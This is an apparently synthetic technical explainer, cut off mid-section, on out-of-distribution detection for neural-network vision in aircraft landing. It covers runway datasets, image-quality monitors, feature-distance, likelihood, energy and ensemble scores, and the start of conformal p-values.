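# Out-of-distribution detection for learned vision systems in aviation: what the statistical tests can and cannot establish

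## Learned vision in aircraft and the assumption it rests on

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that come from somewhere other than the data engineers used to develop and test a machine-learning system. In aviation these systems are mostly neural networks that process camera images. A neural network is a program with many numerical parameters, often millions, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs match the right answers on a large set of examples. Engineers don't write the rule by which such a network recognises a runway, and they can't read it off the parameters afterwards. They rely instead on a record of how well the network did on images they set aside for testing. An out-of-distribution test runs beside the network in flight and raises an alarm when an image looks unlike those test images, which is evidence but not proof that the image is out of distribution.

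The running example here is vision-based landing. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that the Swiss company Daedalean built and flew in a joint project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The paper cites figures that 41% of accidents involving small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing, and that more than 90% of accidents happen in weather good enough to fly by eye. A camera could help the pilot land in such weather, and it needs neither ground equipment nor a satellite signal that someone might jam. Daedalean also uses learned vision to spot other traffic, and Airbus' *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* describes a test airliner meant to taxi, take off and land by camera. A drone might also use learned vision to check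 a landing site for people.

### From a camera image to an aircraft position

The Daedalean system takes six 12-megapixel images a second from a forward-looking camera. A first network, the detector, draws a box around whatever it identifies as a runway, and conventional tracking software links the boxes from one image to the next. Once the pilot or the flight plan has specified a runway, the system passes a 128-by-128-pixel crop around it to a second network, which estimates six numbers that define the runway's outline: the two coordinates of the vanishing point, three angles, and a distance in pixels that locates the threshold, which is the near end of the runway. Six numbers are needed because an aircraft's position and orientation together have six degrees of freedom.

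From here on the software is ordinary geometry. In an image from a single camera, a narrow runway nearby can look the same as a wide one farther away, so the system looks up the true width in a database and computes the aircraft's position relative to the runway. A filter combines the noisy estimates from successive images into a steadier one and outputs the deviation from the desired glide path, along with its uncertainty. On one test approach the guidance slightly underestimated both distance and height, and Balduzzi and colleagues traced the offset to a small error in the database's runway width. No test on images would have detected this error, because there was nothing wrong with the image.

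Other designs have the second network estimate the runway's corners. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025), the network outputs a position and an uncertainty for each corner, and a numerical optimiser then searches for the aircraft position from which the corners of a runway of known size would appear where the network placed them. Corners are easy to label, though trees can hide them. The tolerances are small whichever description the designer picks. A runway several kilometres away may be fewer than ten pixels wide in the image. For a typical approach and camera, corner errors of more than two pixels may put the computed position off by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*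 (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026).

### The scale of the safety target

The same 2026 paper gives the target for transport-category aircraft, which include airliners, as no more than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. That is at most one in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Airlines operate roughly forty million commercial flights a year, and their fatal accident rate is within one or two orders of magnitude of this target.

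It is easy to misapply the number. It limits how often a failure condition of the aircraft may occur, and a failure condition is something like "the landing guidance is wrong and nothing in the cockpit indicates it", which is one of the conditions in the FAA–Daedalean hazard analysis. A bad image is a much smaller event. At six images a second the camera delivers 21,600 an hour, so a network that badly misjudges one image in ten thousand will do so about twice an hour. Whether anything follows depends on the filter, on the other instruments, on the pilot and on whether the aircraft is landing at the time. The arithmetic gets worse if the bad images come in a row, as they would in a bank of fog, because then the filter has no good ones to fall back on. So there is no sense in demanding $10^{-9}$ of a network per image, and equally no sense in quoting a per-image error rate as if it were a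 safety level. (The Daedalean system is for small private aircraft, so the transport figure gives the scale of aviation's ambitions rather than the requirement on that system.)

### Why test results carry over to flight

The per-image error rate still has to come from somewhere, and it comes from held-out data. Write $f(x)$ for the right answer on image $x$, $\hat f(x)$ for the network's answer, and $m$ for a measure of the distance between them. Suppose images arrive at random according to some probability distribution $P$. The quantity an engineer would like to know is the average error over everything $P$ can produce,

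$$E_{\text{out}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[m(\hat f(x), f(x))\big],$$

and the quantity an engineer can measure is the average error $E_{\text{in}}$ on a finite set of images. Statistical learning theory connects the two. A typical result, which Balduzzi and colleagues use to explain their development process, has the form

$$\Pr\big(E_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{in}} < \varepsilon\big) > 1 - \delta.$$

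If the finite set is a random sample from $P$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true average error exceeds the measured one by less than $\varepsilon$. More data makes $\varepsilon$ smaller. The probability comes from the random sampling of the engineers' data, so it doesn't apply to any particular image in flight. The error on some images can be very large even when the average is small.

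The theorem bounds the average failure rate over images drawn from $P$, the same distribution that produced the measured images. If the aircraft meets images from another distribution, the inequality still holds for $P$ but does not bound the failure rate in flight. Suppose all the test images are clear and a network fails on 1% of them. If 5% of the images in service are foggy and it fails on half of those, its failure rate in service is $0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 50\%$, or about 3.5%. Testing on a million more clear images would give a very precise estimate of the 1% but leave the failure rate in service unknown.

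Even without fog, the average error depends on the mix of images. The landing network in the 2026 paper had a median error of 1.9 pixels on its test images but a mean error of 4.4, because a minority of heavily occluded or partly out-of-frame runways produced very large errors. If such images were more or less common in service, the mean would change, even though the test data included each kind of image.

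An input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same probability distribution as the development and test data, and *out-of-distribution* if it comes from another. The distinction depends on the source of the image, not on whether the network's answer is correct. The problem is statistical mainly because an onboard monitor has only the image, which may not be enough to determine its source. A slightly hazy picture, for example, might be an unusual draw from the development distribution or an ordinary draw from a distribution of foggy approaches.

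### Changed appearance and changed content

Images can differ from the development data in appearance or in content. Fog, glare or dirt on the lens can change the appearance of an expected scene. The content can be wrong even in a clear image, such as when the camera is pointed at a road that resembles a runway.

The flight tests of 31 March 2021 in Florida produced one failure of each sort. On the evening flight the system picked up the runway at shorter and shorter distances as the light went, though always at more than one nautical mile, until on the final landing the detector identified no runway and the guidance never engaged. The FAA pilots on board could still see the runway. The camera had a fixed aperture and an exposure limit of 5 milliseconds, so its pictures were a good deal darker than the view from the cockpit. (Severe glare earlier on the same flight did less harm than one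 might expect. The system performed well on all three of those approaches, to a runway that was not in its training data.)

The content failure happened in daylight, while the aircraft was cruising between airports. The system briefly tracked a river because two bridges made the stretch of water between them look like a runway with a threshold and a far end. Under its written requirements, the system must not identify a taxiway, an access road or a closed runway as a runway, but the requirements omit rivers with bridges, a case few people would think to list. We cannot tell from either incident whether an out-of-distribution test would have helped, because the team had not finished implementing theirs and had switched it off for the flights.

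The aircraft lost its guidance in darkness, but the river caused it to receive false information, which is more dangerous. The 2025 paper by Valentin and colleagues warns against relying on the network's own uncertainty estimate to reveal such errors, because the network learns to make that estimate from the same data as everything else. On unfamiliar images, it may therefore be both confident and badly wrong.

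### Written limits

Aviation already restricts where a system may operate through the *operational design domain* (ODD), the written list of conditions under which the learned component is designed to work. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) groups these conditions into environmental parameters (weather, brightness, blur), operational parameters (altitude, speed, pitch and roll) and system-health parameters, such as whether the component must cope with a failed sensor. For the Daedalean system, the list includes a distance of 0.3 to 2 nautical miles from the runway, visibility of at least 4 kilometres and a sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon.

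Where the aircraft can measure an entry, checking it needs no statistics. A clock and an almanac would have ruled out the last landing of that evening. But a list of ranges is much coarser than a probability distribution over images. It usually does not specify how often each condition occurs, and it covers only the conditions its writers thought of. Kaakai and colleagues use the word *novelty* for data that satisfy every parameter on the list but should have been outside it, and would have been if the list had included one more parameter. A smear on the lens is a likely example, since the operating limits above have no entry for the state of the lens. Out-of-distribution tests are useful mainly for images that are within the written limits but unlike the development data.

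### The LARD images

Several experiments in later sections use LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public collection of runway images. The first version, described in *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), has 14,433 training images of 32 runways, all rendered from satellite imagery with Google Earth Studio. Its test set has 2,221 rendered images of other runways and 103 hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings. The aircraft is always within a defined approach cone, and the main task assumes clear daylight, no bad weather and an unobstructed view of the runway.

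Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, enlarged this dataset to about 110,000 images from 260 airports, half of which they reserve for testing. The images come from three virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). Weather and light remain ideal, partly because some of these sources cannot render anything else.

Nearly all the images in these collections are synthetic, including every training image in the first version. For a network trained on them, "in-distribution" means "like a rendering from Google Earth", and a photograph from a real cockpit already departs from that distribution. Ducoffe and colleagues therefore treat the step from rendered to real images as a separate task.

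The new version also comes close to a controlled experiment on appearance. One scenario file specifies the aircraft positions, and each of the five sources renders those positions in its own style, so the written limits are identical across sources and the content is nearly identical. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors with the same architecture and settings, varying only the sources of the training images. The detector trained on X-Plane alone did well on X-Plane images and poorly on those from every other source. A detector trained on all five sources did best on average. Differences in textures and lighting were enough to invalidate a good test result, even though all the images were within the ODD.

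Conversely, another detector in the same study was trained with only runways within the written limits as targets, but it still found 4,632 of 8,178 runways viewed from somewhat outside those limits.

### The parts of a hypothesis test

A monitor that has only the image can use a hypothesis test, which computes a number from the image and checks whether that number would be surprising if the image came from the development distribution. The assumption that the image comes from this distribution is the *null hypothesis*. The number is the *score*, and high scores mean unusual images. The test raises an alarm when the score exceeds the *threshold*.

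Suppose engineers compute the score for 1,000 in-distribution images not used in training, and 50 of them score above 7. With the threshold at 7, the test will flag about 5% of in-distribution images. This false alarm rate is the *level* of the test. Now suppose a new image scores 8.2. The *p-value* is the probability of a score at least this unusual if the null hypothesis is true. Of the 1,000 images, 12 scored at least 8.2, so the p-value is about 1.2%. This is below 5%, so the test raises an alarm.

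People often misread the p-value as the probability that the image is in-distribution. That probability depends on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are foggy, and the test flags 70 of those 100. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which adds 495 false alarms. About 88% of the flagged images are then in-distribution.

*Power* is the probability that the test flags an image from one stated out-of-distribution source, so a test has one level but a separate power for each source. Against this fog, the power is 70%. Against a smeared lens, it might be 8% with the same score and threshold, if a smear barely changes the score. If a source yields scores distributed exactly like those of familiar images, the power is 5%, which is no better than flagging 5% of images at random. The engineers can estimate the level from familiar images alone, but to estimate the power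 they need examples from the unfamiliar source, and nobody can collect a sample of "everything that is not in the development distribution".

An image passes when its score gives too little evidence to reject the null hypothesis, so passing does not prove that the image is familiar. A score of 4, which perhaps 400 of the 1,000 familiar images exceed, gives a p-value of 40% and raises no alarm. But 30% of the foggy images also pass, as do 92% of those taken through the smeared lens.

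The 2025 landing system runs a similar check with a different null hypothesis, that the errors in the estimated corners follow the uncertainties the network attached to them. Four corners have eight coordinates. Fitting the aircraft's position and orientation uses up six, and the remaining two measure how far the corners are from any possible view of a runway with the known dimensions. If the null hypothesis holds, the squared misfit, weighted by the uncertainties, roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, which exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. A value of 9.2 would have a p-value of 1%. But the check accepts four wrong corners if they happen to form a possible view of the runway from somewhere the aircraft is not, because they leave no misfit.

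## From an image to a score

A hypothesis test requires a single number per image, but each camera image consists of hundreds of thousands of numbers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean studied how to reduce an image to a single number in a joint project that ended in May 2021. The project's public report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), states that no technique can give a definite yes or no on whether an image comes from the right distribution, and that a test can at most supply evidence for or against.

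One reason is that the distributions overlap. Suppose a score follows a normal distribution on clear approaches, and the same distribution shifted up by one standard deviation on hazy ones. A threshold that flags 5% of the clear images then flags 26% of the hazy ones, and no other rule based on that score flags more of them at the same false alarm rate. If the shift were three standard deviations, the threshold would flag 91% of the hazy images.

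The other reason is that images are large. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has three values per pixel, or 786,432 values. Even a table of their covariances, which is only a crude description of how the values vary together, has about 309 billion distinct entries, and the first version of LARD has 14,433 training images for estimating them. Cima and colleagues add that the images a camera could capture, for example over Switzerland in the intended conditions, occupy only a small and hard-to-characterise part of the space of possible images. Almost everything else in that space looks like random noise. Every practical test therefore first reduces the image to a few numbers.

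### What the reduced values can establish

Write $\pi$ for the reduction, so that $\pi(x)$ is the short list of numbers computed from image $x$. If images follow the distribution $P$, their reduced values follow a distribution that $P$ and $\pi$ determine between them, written $\pi_*P$:

$$x \sim P \;\Longrightarrow\; \pi(x) \sim \pi_*P.$$

If the reduced values don't follow $\pi_*P$, then the images don't follow $P$. But the reduced values can follow $\pi_*P$ even when the images don't follow $P$, because very different images can have the same reduced values.

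For example, a patch of 10,000 grey pixels might show a runway, with 8,000 pixels of grass at grey level 90, 1,800 of asphalt at 150, and 200 of white paint at 240. Its brightness (the mean) is 103.8 on a scale that ends at 255. Its contrast (the standard deviation) is 30.1. Its entropy, which measures how evenly the pixels spread over the grey levels, is 0.82 bits. The same pixels can be rearranged to show a road, with the asphalt curved and the paint along the middle instead of in stripes across the near end. All three numbers stay the same because none of them depends on where a pixel is. Counting edges might separate the two pictures, but one can draw the road so that the edge count matches too.

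The lost information limits the power of any test built on the reduced values, however clever. If $Q$ is the unfamiliar source and $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate, then

$$\text{power} \;\le\; \alpha + \mathrm{TV}(\pi_*P,\ \pi_*Q),$$

where the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A reduction can shrink this distance but never increase it. If every road had a matching runway, as in the example, the distance would be zero and the test would flag roads no more often than runways. How much a match is worth therefore depends on how much of the image the reduction keeps, and Cima and colleagues would like engineers to measure that.

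A score may use the pixels alone or the network's response to them. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) would reserve the name "out-of-distribution monitor" for scores computed from the input. When a score comes from inside the network, they argue, nobody can tell whether an anomaly is due to an unfamiliar image or to the network's poor handling of a familiar one. Most of the literature uses the name for both kinds of score, and most of the scores below have this ambiguity.

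### Measured image properties

The simplest way to reduce an image to numbers is to measure properties that an engineer chose and can explain. Cima and colleagues call these image quality metrics and suggest brightness, contrast and entropy, each with an acceptable range. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists faults and conditions that change a system's inputs. Many of them would plausibly affect these metrics, such as a camera that produces blurred pictures, a worn mounting that vibrates, or more fog than the designers anticipated.

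An average over a whole image can hide something important in a small part of it. One picture in the EASA–Daedalean report contains a helicopter that occupies a single pixel out of 12 million. Computing the same metrics separately for each part of the image helps, since a patch washed out by the sun then stands out even if the overall brightness is normal. Another remedy is the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, a table of how often each pair of grey levels occurs side by side, which, unlike an average, depends on how the pixels are arranged. But people still choose which properties to measure, and they leave some out. The list also has to stay short, because the data must cover the combinations of these properties. With ten bins per property, four properties make 10,000 combinations and twenty make $10^{20}$.

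Software often adjusts an image before the network receives it, and the adjustment can keep the monitor from detecting a problem. Suppose a dusk image uses only the grey levels from 0 to 25. Multiplying every value by ten gives it an ordinary brightness, so it passes a brightness check made after that step. The image still has at most 26 distinct grey levels, which limits its entropy to 4.7 bits out of a possible 8, and the camera's noise is now ten times as large. Cima and colleagues describe this as a switch to another parameter, which perhaps nobody is tracking. The corrected picture may hold less information than one taken in good light, or different information. Such a correction would be tempting in a case like the evening landing in Florida, where the detector found no runway in the camera's dark images. The monitor should measure brightness before the correction, or measure something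 that the correction does not restore.

### The DLR monitor for people on a landing site

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) built a monitor of this kind and collected flight data for it. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which an air taxi is about to land and a neural network checks images from a downward-facing camera for people on the site. The aircraft must not land if anyone is there, so missing a person is much worse than a false detection, although false detections could eventually leave an aircraft with nowhere to land.

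Torens and colleagues interviewed experts on environment perception and settled on four properties, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- brightness, the mean grey level divided by 255;
- saturation, the mean strength of colour, which haze tends to lower;
- entropy, $H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p(i)\log_2 p(i)$ divided by its maximum of 8 bits, where $p(i)$ is the share of pixels at grey level $i$;
- edges, the share of pixels whose value is 25 or more after a Laplace filter, which responds to abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

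They use entropy as a stand-in for contrast, which has no standard definition.

To set limits, they compute each property for every training image and fit a beta distribution to the results. This distribution describes quantities between 0 and 1, and its density is proportional to $v^{a-1}(1-v)^{b-1}$, where $a$ and $b$ determine its shape. They cut off both ends of the fitted curve at a chosen quantile, beyond which there is too little training data to justify trust in the network. The design also has fixed limits, meant to remove very dark or extremely blurred images regardless of the training data.

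Four properties need a rule for combining them. An obvious one is to flag the image if any property is outside its limits. This rule adds up the false alarms of four checks, and it ignores how the properties vary together. Entropy and edges, for instance, plausibly rise together, since a detailed scene has plenty of both. An image with high entropy and few edges would then be odd even if each value is acceptable by itself. The DLR design therefore also uses the Mahalanobis distance,

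$$d(v) = \sqrt{(v-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v-\mu)},$$

where $v$ holds the four values, $\mu$ their means over the training images and $\Sigma$ their covariances. Consider two properties with a correlation of 0.9, measured in standard deviations from their means. An image at $(2, 2)$ has a distance of 2.1, and an image at $(2, -2)$ has a distance of 8.9, although both are equally far from the mean in the ordinary sense.

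In October 2022 the team flew a six-rotor drone twelve times at an airfield near Cochstedt, with mannequins in place of people, and recorded 6,993 images. For the last flight they stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The edges value distinguished the taped images, since it was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 on the other images. Brightness, saturation and entropy would not have revealed the tape, because they were distributed much as on the untaped flights.

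The separation is complete, but it was shown for only one artificial fault, over one airfield in good weather. Torens and colleagues compare the values themselves and conclude that detecting blur this way "might be feasible", but they give no false alarm rate for the fitted limits. Fresh snow or smooth concrete would presumably also lower the edges value, even with a clean lens.

On the same flights, the network performed better on images taken within the written limits on altitude, speed and camera angle. Across 587 labelled images, its precision (the share of its detections that were correct) was 0.74, and its recall (the share of mannequins it found) was 0.51. On the images taken at 20 to 50 metres, at no more than 10 metres per second and with the camera near vertical, precision was 0.96 and recall 0.87. The image monitor did not contribute to this improvement, because its four image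 properties were not used to select the images.

### The same properties on runway images

Dario and colleagues rebuilt the four-property monitor for runway detection. They fitted beta distributions to LARD training images, flagged any image with a property beyond its quantile limits, and tested the monitor on 2,212 rendered images of other runways. Then they corrupted the test images in five ways at three strengths. They report separately how often the monitor rejected images that the runway detector got wrong and images that it got right. Adding the two rates gives the share of all images flagged:

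| Corruption | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 81% | 98% | 100% |
| Defocus blur | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| Fog | 40% | 79% | 95% |
| Frosted blur | 20% | 19% | 72% |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The monitor also flagged 19% of the uncorrupted images, though not all of these were false alarms, since the test set includes some images from outside the operating limits. It therefore flagged images with mild or medium frosted blur about as often as uncorrupted ones. Yet medium frosted blur raised the share of images on which the runway detector failed from 20% to 39%, and the monitor accepted about 85% of those failures.

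The edges value that revealed the tape in Cochstedt did not help here. A likely explanation is that frosted glass displaces light over short distances, swapping neighbouring pixels. This barely changes brightness, saturation and entropy, and it keeps much of the sharp local detail that an out-of-focus lens would smooth away. The two effects are therefore different sources for this monitor, although a pilot would call both "blur".

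### Distance to the training features

The intermediate layers of a trained network reduce an image to lists of numbers called features, so nobody has to design a separate reduction. The final layer uses these features to compute the answer. A distance score measures how far the features of a new image are from those of the training images.

The Mahalanobis distance can be computed from features in the same way as from measured properties. With 384 features, the covariance table is a manageable size, with 73,920 distinct entries rather than 309 billion. But one mean and one covariance table can describe only one ellipsoidal cloud. Suppose the training images come from a flight simulator and a virtual globe, and their features form two separate clouds. The mean then lies in the gap between them, and an image whose features equal the mean gets a score of zero, the lowest possible, although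 it resembles no training image.

Nearest-neighbour scores avoid this by measuring the distance to actual examples. If $f(x)$ are the features of the new image and $f_{(k)}$ are those of the $k$-th closest training image, the score is

$$s(x) = \lVert f(x) - f_{(k)} \rVert.$$

With $k=1$, a single stray training image makes its whole neighbourhood count as familiar, so engineers choose a larger $k$. The aircraft has to carry the stored features and search them for every new image. The stored set also needs cleaning. Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 LARD training images against the operating limits they had set, found that only 7,868 complied, and discarded the rest before training. If they had kept the rest, views from outside the limits would have counted as familiar under a distance score.

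Both distances can miss whatever the network has learned to ignore. A runway network learns features that help it locate runways and may discard everything else, so an unfamiliar object that doesn't change those features doesn't change the score. The river that the Daedalean system tracked raises a related problem. A network may mistake a river for a runway because their features are similar, in which case the distance is small when an alarm would be most useful.

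### Reconstruction error and likelihood

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress. Its encoder $h$ squeezes the image through a narrow middle layer, its decoder $g$ tries to rebuild the image from what got through, and training adjusts both to make the rebuilt image resemble the original. The score is the reconstruction error,

$$s(x) = \lVert x - g(h(x)) \rVert^2.$$

An autoencoder trained on images of runway approaches is expected to learn to rebuild those images and to do badly on anything else. Principal component analysis is an older method that works the same way but restricts the encoder and decoder to linear operations. It amounts to fitting a low-dimensional ellipsoid to the data.

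The error is a sum over all pixels, so large regions dominate it. A distant runway 10 pixels wide and 60 long covers 600 of the 262,144 pixels in a 512-by-512 image, or 0.2%. If the autoencoder rebuilds the fields around it well, replacing the runway with a road may hardly change the total. An unfamiliar image can also be easy to rebuild. Fog, for example, removes detail, so less information has to pass through the middle layer. Cima and colleagues describe an experimental taxiing system that used an autoencoder to recognise unfamiliar images. Its designers wrote that the autoencoder was not a trusted component, and they did not use it to enforce safety.

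A seemingly more principled score comes from a generative model, which assigns every image a probability density $p(x)$. The score is $-\log p(x)$, so improbable images get high scores. Nalisnick and colleagues showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019) that this can fail completely. They trained several kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs, so a test that flags improbable images would have accepted nearly all the house numbers.

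The result is less paradoxical than it sounds, because in high dimensions an image can have a high probability density and still be very unlike the images the distribution typically produces. Imagine static in which each of the 786,432 values of an image is an independent draw from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one. The image with the highest density is uniform grey, with every value at zero. Yet in the images this process actually produces, the squares of the values add up to about 786,432, give or take a thousand or two, so uniform grey practically never turns up. House-number pictures are smoother than the CIFAR photographs, and smooth pictures tend to get high densities. A foggy approach might therefore get a higher likelihood score than a clear one, and so appear more familiar.

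Researchers then proposed several fixes. Nalisnick and colleagues later proposed a test that also flags unusually high likelihoods. Ren and colleagues (2019) divided the likelihood by the likelihood from a second model trained on perturbed images, to cancel the background's contribution. Serrà and colleagues (2020) corrected for how much ordinary compression software could shrink the image. Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) examined normalising flows, which use reversible steps to convert complicated data into a simple bell-shaped distribution. They found that flows trained on raw pixels mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, regardless of what the picture shows, and that flows trained on features from a pretrained network did considerably better. Most recent work has taken this last approach.

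### Confidence and energy

Many networks already compute something that looks like a score. A classifier produces one raw number $z_i$ per class, and the softmax function turns these into positive values that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The largest $p_i$ is the network's confidence, and $1 - \max_i p_i$ can serve as the score. It costs nothing to compute.

The confidence can be read as a probability only if it matches how often the network is right. For example, the network should be right on 70% of the images on which it is 70% confident. Cima and colleagues report that researchers found this roughly true of neural networks in 2005 but no longer true by 2017, after networks had grown and training techniques had changed. Engineers can use held-out data to rescale the confidences so that they match accuracy again. But that data is in-distribution, so the rescaling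 guarantees nothing about the out-of-distribution images that the test is supposed to find.

Softmax also discards information. Raw outputs of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 88%, and so do raw outputs of 12 and 10, because only the difference matters. The energy score keeps the overall size:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{z_i}.$$

The energy is $-2.1$ in the first case and $-12.1$ in the second. Higher energy means a weaker response from the network, and the hope is that unfamiliar images produce a weaker response than familiar ones.

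A general-purpose score can fail badly on a particular kind of unfamiliar image. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) computed energy scores from a network trained to label street scenes. They measured the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a more unusual score than a familiar one, where 50% is guessing. Energy reached 50% for street scenes with obstacles lying on the road and 49% for dense artificial fog. A nearest-neighbour score on the same network reached 68% and 57%. GradNorm, a score based on the network's internal gradients, reached 98% in the fog but only 45%, worse than guessing, on scenes with artificially inserted objects. These results come from driving scenes and a single network, so the figures don't transfer to runways.

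An object detector is harder to score because it gives confidences only for the boxes it draws. On the last landing in Florida, the detector drew no box, so a monitor that uses only box confidences would have had no input.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Running the same network twice on the same image yields no new information, since the answer will be identical. An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately, perhaps from different random starting values. With $M$ networks $\hat f_1, \dots, \hat f_M$ and mean answer $\bar f$, the score is the spread of their answers:

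$$s(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert \hat f_m(x) - \bar f(x) \rVert^2.$$

Suppose five networks estimate the horizontal position of a runway corner. On a familiar image, their estimates are 99, 100, 100, 100 and 101 pixels, with a variance of 0.4. On an unfamiliar image, they are 92, 97, 101, 108 and 112, with a variance of 52. Training brings the networks' estimates close together on images like those in the training data, but each network extrapolates differently to other images.

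Cima and colleagues compare this to an old aviation practice in which separate teams write versions of the same software, so that one version's mistakes are unlikely to recur in the others. The networks in an ensemble are much less independent, because they usually share training data and labels, and often an architecture, so they may also share mistakes. If all five mistook the river for a runway and put its corners in the same place, the spread would be small. Ensembles also multiply the computing load on the aircraft by the number of networks.

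A variant that needs less computation adds noise to the image and runs a single network repeatedly. Another treats successive camera frames as repeated measurements, after correcting for the aircraft's movement. Both can reveal unstable answers, but they may miss errors caused by a bank of fog or a smear on the lens, which is the same in every frame and may produce a stable but wrong answer.

### Scores from large pretrained models

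A distance or likelihood score can only reflect differences that its features capture, and features trained for one narrow task leave out much of what is in an image. Some recent work therefore takes features from large vision models that other organisations have pretrained on huge, varied image collections. Such a model runs alongside the operational network and needs no access to its internals.

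Keser and colleagues passed street scenes from the Cityscapes collection, the training data of the network they wanted to protect, through four families of pretrained models and described the resulting features in several ways. The simplest score is the average cosine similarity to the $n$ training images,

$$c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{f(x)\cdot f_i}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert f_i\rVert},$$

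where low values are unusual. The most elaborate is a normalising flow $g_\theta$, which gives the features a log-density

$$\log p(f) = \log \mathcal N\big(g_\theta(f)\,|\,0, I\big) + \log\left|\det J_{g_\theta}(f)\right|.$$

The first term is the density of the transformed features under a standard bell curve. The second term corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes space around $f$.

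The paper's best combination was a flow on features from Grounding DINO, a model pretrained to find objects from text descriptions. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it missed 16% of the scenes with real obstacles on the road and 2% of those with artificially inserted objects. (The paper calls these misses "false positives" because it counts familiar images as the positive class.) Average cosine similarity on the same features missed 83% of the scenes with inserted objects, because averaging hid evidence that the features contained.

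Results for weather were more mixed. The same combination missed none of the images with dense artificial fog but 36% of those with thin fog, which may be tolerable if thin fog does little harm. It missed none of the images with artificial raindrops on the lens but 35% of the images of real rain, so testing only on artificial rain would not have revealed these misses.

The choice of pretrained model matters at least as much as the choice of score. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares six pretrained models without further training and finds that DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, does best by a large margin when combined with nearest neighbours. But features that work well for detecting one kind of change may work poorly for another. In the driving benchmark, DINOv2 was among the weakest at recognising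 fog, and two of its larger versions missed between 54% and 84% of the images with dense fog, depending on the version and the score. This is possibly because the model gives a street the same features in any weather, which helps with recognising streets but makes changes in the weather hard to detect.

The landing network that Valentin and colleagues published in 2026 brings this approach to runways. They took a small version of DINOv2 and trained it further on LARD images to locate runway corners. It divides an image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and describes each patch by 384 features. Individual features have no clear meaning, so the team wrote each patch's list as a combination of a few "atoms" from a learned dictionary of 512:

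$$z_p \approx x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2 + \dots + x_{512}\, d_{512}, \qquad \text{with most } x_j = 0.$$

Here $z_p$ is the list of features for patch $p$, each $d_j$ is an atom, and $x_j$ is the amount of that atom in the patch. An atom counts as content if its pattern of activity stays the same across the four image sources, as one would hope for a runway edge. It counts as style if the pattern varies with the source, as colour grading does.

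The score depends on which atoms are active in the image. A logistic regression adds up weighted yes-or-no entries for the atoms and converts the total into a probability. It needed only 34 of the 512 atoms, 78% of them content atoms. On an artificial dataset derived from LARD, it ranked an unfamiliar image as more unusual than a familiar one 96% of the time. An engineer could inspect the 34 atoms behind an alarm, which is hardly possible with a distance in 384 dimensions.

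Unlike the other scores in this section, a logistic regression learns from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, so the 96% describes its performance on unfamiliar images made the same way as those in that dataset. The further training on runways may also have made the model worse at recognising unfamiliar images. In the comparison of six models, DINOv2 became worse at this on three of the four test collections after further training on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

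## What false-alarm rate can be guaranteed

A raw score is hard to compare with a requirement. A Mahalanobis distance of 9 may be ordinary for one network and extreme for another, and converting it into a probability with a bell curve or a beta distribution assumes that the data follow that distribution. *Conformal prediction*, a family of statistical methods, avoids this assumption by ranking the new score among the scores of held-out familiar images. The ranking gives a bound on the false alarm rate that holds for any score, even a poor one. The bound requires the held-out images and the new one to be exchangeable, which is hard to achieve with images of runways.

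### The conformal p-value

Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the scores of $n$ calibration images that played no part in training the network or designing the score, and let $s$ be the score of a new image. The conformal p-value is

$$u = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \text{ is at least as unusual as } s\}}{n+1}.$$

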